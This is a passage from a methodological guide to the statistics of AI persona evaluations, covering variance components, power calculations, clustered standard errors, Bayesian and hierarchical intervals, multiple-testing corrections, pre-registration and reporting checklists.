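The evaluator then uses the components to decide what to add. The Stanford AIMS Lab textbook chapter *Reliability* describes this method for choosing how many items and raters are needed to reach a target reliability. Suppose that in the pilot the persona effect had a standard deviation of 0.15 between models, 0.10 between wordings, 0.05 between judges and 0.25 between items, plus 0.60 from sampling. These figures are invented, and the calculation ignores interactions among three or more factors.

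| Design | Responses | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 960 | 0.121 |
| Twice the samples per item | 1,920 | 0.120 |
| Twice the wordings | 1,920 | 0.114 |
| Twice the items | 1,920 | 0.113 |
| Twice the models | 1,920 | 0.103 |

Doubling the number of models helps most, although models don't have the largest standard deviation, because the pilot has only three of them.

None of these designs is good enough for the claim. Power is the probability that a study will find a significant effect if the effect is real. For 80% power at the 5% level, the effect has to be about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 + 0.84), so detecting an effect of 0.2 requires a standard error of about 0.071. Twelve models, eight wordings, three judges and 64 items would reach that standard error with one sample per item, but testing every combination would take 12,288 responses.

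The evaluator can avoid most of that work by rotating the wordings, so that each model answers each item with only one of the eight. This takes 1,536 responses and gives a standard error of 0.074. For a claim about one deployed model with its own persona prompt, 64 items with two samples each would be enough, or 256 responses in total. In this example, the general claim needs six times as many responses as the specific one even with an efficient design, and it probably needs somewhat more than these normal approximations suggest because of the few-families problem.

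The last step is to test the result on fresh items and on a model family that the pilot didn't include. If the effect disappears on that family, the general claim is doubtful. If the effect holds, the claim has more support, but one extra family isn't enough to establish it.

Fresh items must also come from source questions that the pilot didn't use. Qiu's first analysis separated pilot templates from test templates, but most of the pilot's original questions also appeared in the test set in an easier or harder version. Separating the original questions left the main result unchanged, but one of the secondary corrections then performed worse. A persona evaluator who has a model turn 20 scenarios into 200 items should likewise keep all versions of a scenario together, either in the pilot or in the test set.

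### Counting independent responses

The same reasoning gives the number of responses needed to compare two rates. If the rates are p₁ and p₂, then 80% power at the 5% level takes

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

independent responses per condition. To tell a rate of 0.5 from a rate of 0.7, this is 7.84 × 0.46 / 0.04, or about 90. Telling 0.5 from 0.6 takes about 384, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the number.

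Testing the same items with and without the persona lowers these numbers, because a difficult item affects both scores. If responses to the same item correlate at 0.3 between the two conditions, the 90 falls to about 63. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends analysing such paired differences whenever two models answer the same questions. By the paper's formula, one of its examples needs about 727 questions to detect a 3-point difference, though the paper reports 969. The two scores in that example each have a variance of 1/12 and correlate at 0.5, so their difference has a variance of 1/12, but the paper uses 1/9.

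These numbers assume independent responses, and repeats of one item are not independent evidence about other items. Suppose an evaluator reaches 90 by asking nine questions ten times each. If one question happens to invite threats from Vader, all ten of its responses will tend to contain them. With a correlation of 0.5 between responses to the same item, the 90 responses are worth

90 / (1 + 9 × 0.5) = 16

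independent ones. The repeats do count in full if the claim concerns only those nine questions. In that case, the differences between the questions are not error, and an interval that includes them is too wide. In Zhou and colleagues' data, treating all runs as independent made intervals too narrow for new problems but about twice as wide as they should be for a fixed set.

### Clustered standard errors

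Clustered standard errors correct for this dependence. The evaluator puts related responses into clusters, adds up the deviations from the average within each cluster, and only then squares them:

SE = (1 / n) × √(Σ over clusters of (Σ (s − s̄))²),

where s is the score of one response, s̄ is the average score and n is the total number of responses. If the scores in a cluster tend to be high or low together, their deviations add up and the error grows. If they are unrelated, the deviations mostly cancel and the result is close to the ordinary standard error.

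Suppose a model answers ten items five times each, always staying in character on seven of them and never on the other three. The rate is 0.7, and treating the 50 responses as independent gives a standard error of √(0.21 / 50), or 0.065. In the clustered formula, each of the seven items contributes (5 × 0.3)² and each of the three contributes (5 × −0.7)². These sum to 52.5, so the standard error is √52.5 / 50, or 0.145. Ten independent responses would give the same standard error, because the repeats added no information.

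Separate items can also form a cluster if they share a source. On DROP, which asks several questions about each text passage, Miller measured a clustered error three times the ordinary error. On a maths test that translates the same questions into several languages, the clustered error was nearly twice the ordinary error. In Qiu's experiment, scores on 100 maths problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points when the problems came from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when they came from ten.

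This kind of correction is unreliable with few clusters. Qiu tested a related method that resamples whole clusters. Its intervals should contain the true score 95% of the time, but they did so 85% of the time with ten templates, 53% with two code repositories and never with one. A persona evaluation with three models has the same problem if it treats models as clusters. Qiu got much better intervals for the average success rate by taking the correlation within clusters from earlier data, but this didn't work for the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts.

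### Small samples and hierarchical models

The usual 95% confidence interval, 1.96 standard errors either side of the mean, relies on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent values are roughly normally distributed. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated evaluations with known success rates and checked how often these intervals contained the true rate. They did so 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often in smaller evaluations. The bootstrap, which Personascope used, also gave intervals that were too narrow. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval instead.

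A simple Bayesian interval starts by treating every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After S successes and F failures, the plausible rates follow a Beta(1 + S, 1 + F) distribution, and the interval covers its middle 95%. If none of 8 answers is harmful, the interval runs from 0.003 to 0.34, close to the Wilson interval.

For clustered items, only a Bayesian model that gave each cluster its own success rate was accurate at every sample size they tried. The comparison somewhat favours that model, since they generated the data from the distributions it assumed. When they checked some mismatched assumptions, the Bayesian intervals generally still did no worse than the usual ones.

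Hierarchical models extend this idea to several facets at once. Zhou and colleagues point to work by Luettgau and colleagues (2025), whose HiBayES framework fits hierarchical Bayesian models to evaluation data. For a persona evaluation, such a model could include an average persona effect and a separate departure from it for each model, wording and item. It estimates all of these together and pulls noisy individual results towards the average. If the average effect is m, one model's measured effect is d with standard error SE, and true effects vary between models with standard deviation τ, the adjusted estimate is roughly

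m + (d − m) × τ² / (τ² + SE²).

Suppose personas raise harmful answers by 0.20 on average, with a τ of 0.10, and one model shows an increase of 0.40 with a standard error of 0.15. The adjusted estimate is 0.26. The model may really be unusual, but much of its distance from the average is probably noise.

Three models provide little information about τ, so the result depends heavily on what the evaluator assumed about τ beforehand. The evaluator should try several reasonable assumptions and report how much the result changes.

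### Selective reporting

All these calculations assume that the evaluator didn't choose which result to report after seeing the data. Ten personas, five traits and three judges give 150 possible comparisons. If no persona had any effect, an average of 7.5 comparisons would still be significant at the 5% level, and a paper that reported only those would look convincing.

Selection also exaggerates real effects. If the true effect is 0.20 and the standard error is 0.15, an estimate has to reach 0.29 to be significant. Every significant positive estimate therefore overstates the effect by at least 47%.

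The simplest correction, Bonferroni, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. *Lecture Board Readability as an AI-Measurable Predictor of Perceived Teaching Clarity* (Hirschenberger, Segal and Ben Zion, 2026) applied it to 18 correlations between a model's ratings of lecture boards and students' survey answers, which lowered the threshold from 0.05 to 0.0028. Six correlations were significant before the correction and three after it.

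Holm's method gives the same protection against any false positive but misses fewer real effects. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 / 18, the next smallest with 0.05 / 17, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold.

A Bonferroni correction for 150 tests lowers the significance threshold to 0.00033. Distinguishing rates of 0.5 and 0.7 then takes about 226 responses per condition instead of 90. An evaluator who names one main comparison in advance can test it at the ordinary threshold and label the other 149 as exploratory.

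Pre-registration lets readers verify that choice. Before collecting the main data, the evaluator publishes a time-stamped plan that names the main comparison, the persona prompts, the judges, the number of samples and the rules for handling refusals and failed responses. Readers can then see which results the evaluator planned to examine. Salomon and colleagues' plan, for example, did not include the librarian's refusal to code.

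A registered plan is weaker protection here than in a clinical trial, because a persona evaluation can take minutes and someone could run it privately, see which persona "works" and then register that comparison. A test on new items written by someone else, or on a model released after the registration date, would be harder to rig.

### Why no number of runs fits every study

The number of repeats that researchers recommend or use ranges from two to about 100. *Do Repetitions Matter?* (Alvarado Gonzalez, Bruno Hernandez and colleagues, 2025) recommends at least two runs. Potatmitis and colleagues used 30 for their reasoning tests, after calculating that they needed at least nine to show that scores vary too much for a 5-point difference to be reliable. Hirschenberger and colleagues chose 50, and *One Run Is Not Enough* (2026) repeats each data-science prompt about 100 times to see the whole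 distribution of responses.

The advice to use two runs comes from a test of eight models on 105 maths problems, in English and Spanish and with two kinds of prompt. Each model answered everything three times at a temperature of 0.7. In 10 of 12 comparisons, a single run ranked at least one pair of models differently from the majority vote of all three runs. Using two runs removed about 83% of these reversals.

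That figure probably overstates the reliability of two runs, because they already make up two thirds of the data behind the majority vote. The reversals also mattered less than they might seem, because reversing just one of the 28 pairs among eight models was enough to count a comparison as unstable. Going from one run to three changed none of the conclusions about which differences were significant, and it reduced the standard error by only about 5%. The study gives good reason to distrust the exact order of closely ranked models after one run, but it gives little reason to think that two runs are enough to establish that order.

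The rule of 50 rests on a single photograph of a lecture board, which Hirschenberger and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate 5,000 times with one prompt. They drew samples of increasing size and saw the error of the average level off at around 50. But the error falls in proportion to 1 / √N, and such a curve has no natural stopping point. Where it seems to flatten depends on how someone draws the graph. The number of runs for a chosen standard error is

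N = (σ / SE)²,

where σ is the standard deviation of the individual ratings. In an earlier test on two other images, σ was 0.48 for one and 0.75 for the other. A standard error of 0.1 would take 23 ratings of the first image and 56 of the second, even though the model and prompt were the same.

With 50 ratings per image, the team collected more than 130,000 ratings to compare 56 courses. The correlations with student surveys hardly changed when the team used one image per lecture instead of up to three, so the number of courses limited the precision far more than the number of ratings did. Stable ratings also weren't necessarily accurate. Claude's readability ratings correlated at only 0.29 with the average of four human raters, while each human rater correlated at 0.45, on average, with the other three.

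The value of a second run also varies. In Miller's example, questions range evenly from impossible to certain, and a second answer to each cuts the variance of the score by a third. For Zhou and colleagues' typical model, which nearly always passed or always failed a given problem, a second run would cut the variance by about 13%.

The number of judges needed also depends on what they rate. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues had three of their seven models rate how strongly ADHD symptoms came across in texts that all seven had written in character. For a single text, one judge's ratings had a reliability of 0.90. After 18 turns of conversation, reliability fell to 0.69, and it would take the average of four such judges to get back to 0.90.

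Even with 50 runs per condition, the average rating for the moderate persona ranged from 10.0 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 18.6 for GPT 5.1, a gap that more runs wouldn't remove.

Evaluators can estimate how many replications they need instead of copying a number from elsewhere. *ReliableEval* (Lior, Habba and colleagues, 2025) gives a method for estimating how many rewordings of a prompt an evaluation needs for a meaningful result. For repeated runs, evaluators can estimate the number from a pilot with at least two samples per item.

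### What to report

Readers can judge whether a study has enough replication only if the evaluators say what they varied. An author checklist reprinted in *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026) includes instructions to name the sources of variation behind error bars and to say whether the bars show a standard deviation or a standard error. A standard deviation of 0.10 across 25 runs corresponds to a standard error of only 0.02 for their average. Miller recommends reporting the number of questions and clusters next to each score. For a persona evaluation, a full account would include the following.

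| Part of the study | What to state |
|---|---|
| Claim | The main comparison, the smallest effect that matters, and whether the evaluators fixed both before seeing the data |
| Models | Dated versions, providers, dates of the runs and number of model families |
| Persona prompts | The full text of every wording, including the prompts for the condition without the persona |
| Items | Their number, who or what wrote them, and how many separate scenarios or templates they come from |
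| Sampling | Temperature, length limit, samples per item, and seeds if the evaluators set any |
| Judges | Dated versions, full rubric, which judge marked which responses, and agreement with human raters |
| Failed responses | The number of refusals, empty responses and cut-off responses, and how each affected the score |
| Results | The average effect with its interval, and separate effects for each model, wording and judge |
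| Uncertainty | Which sources of variation the interval covers, how the evaluators calculated it, and which responses they clustered |
| Selection | Every persona, trait, wording and judge they tried, any correction for multiple tests, and departures from the registered plan |
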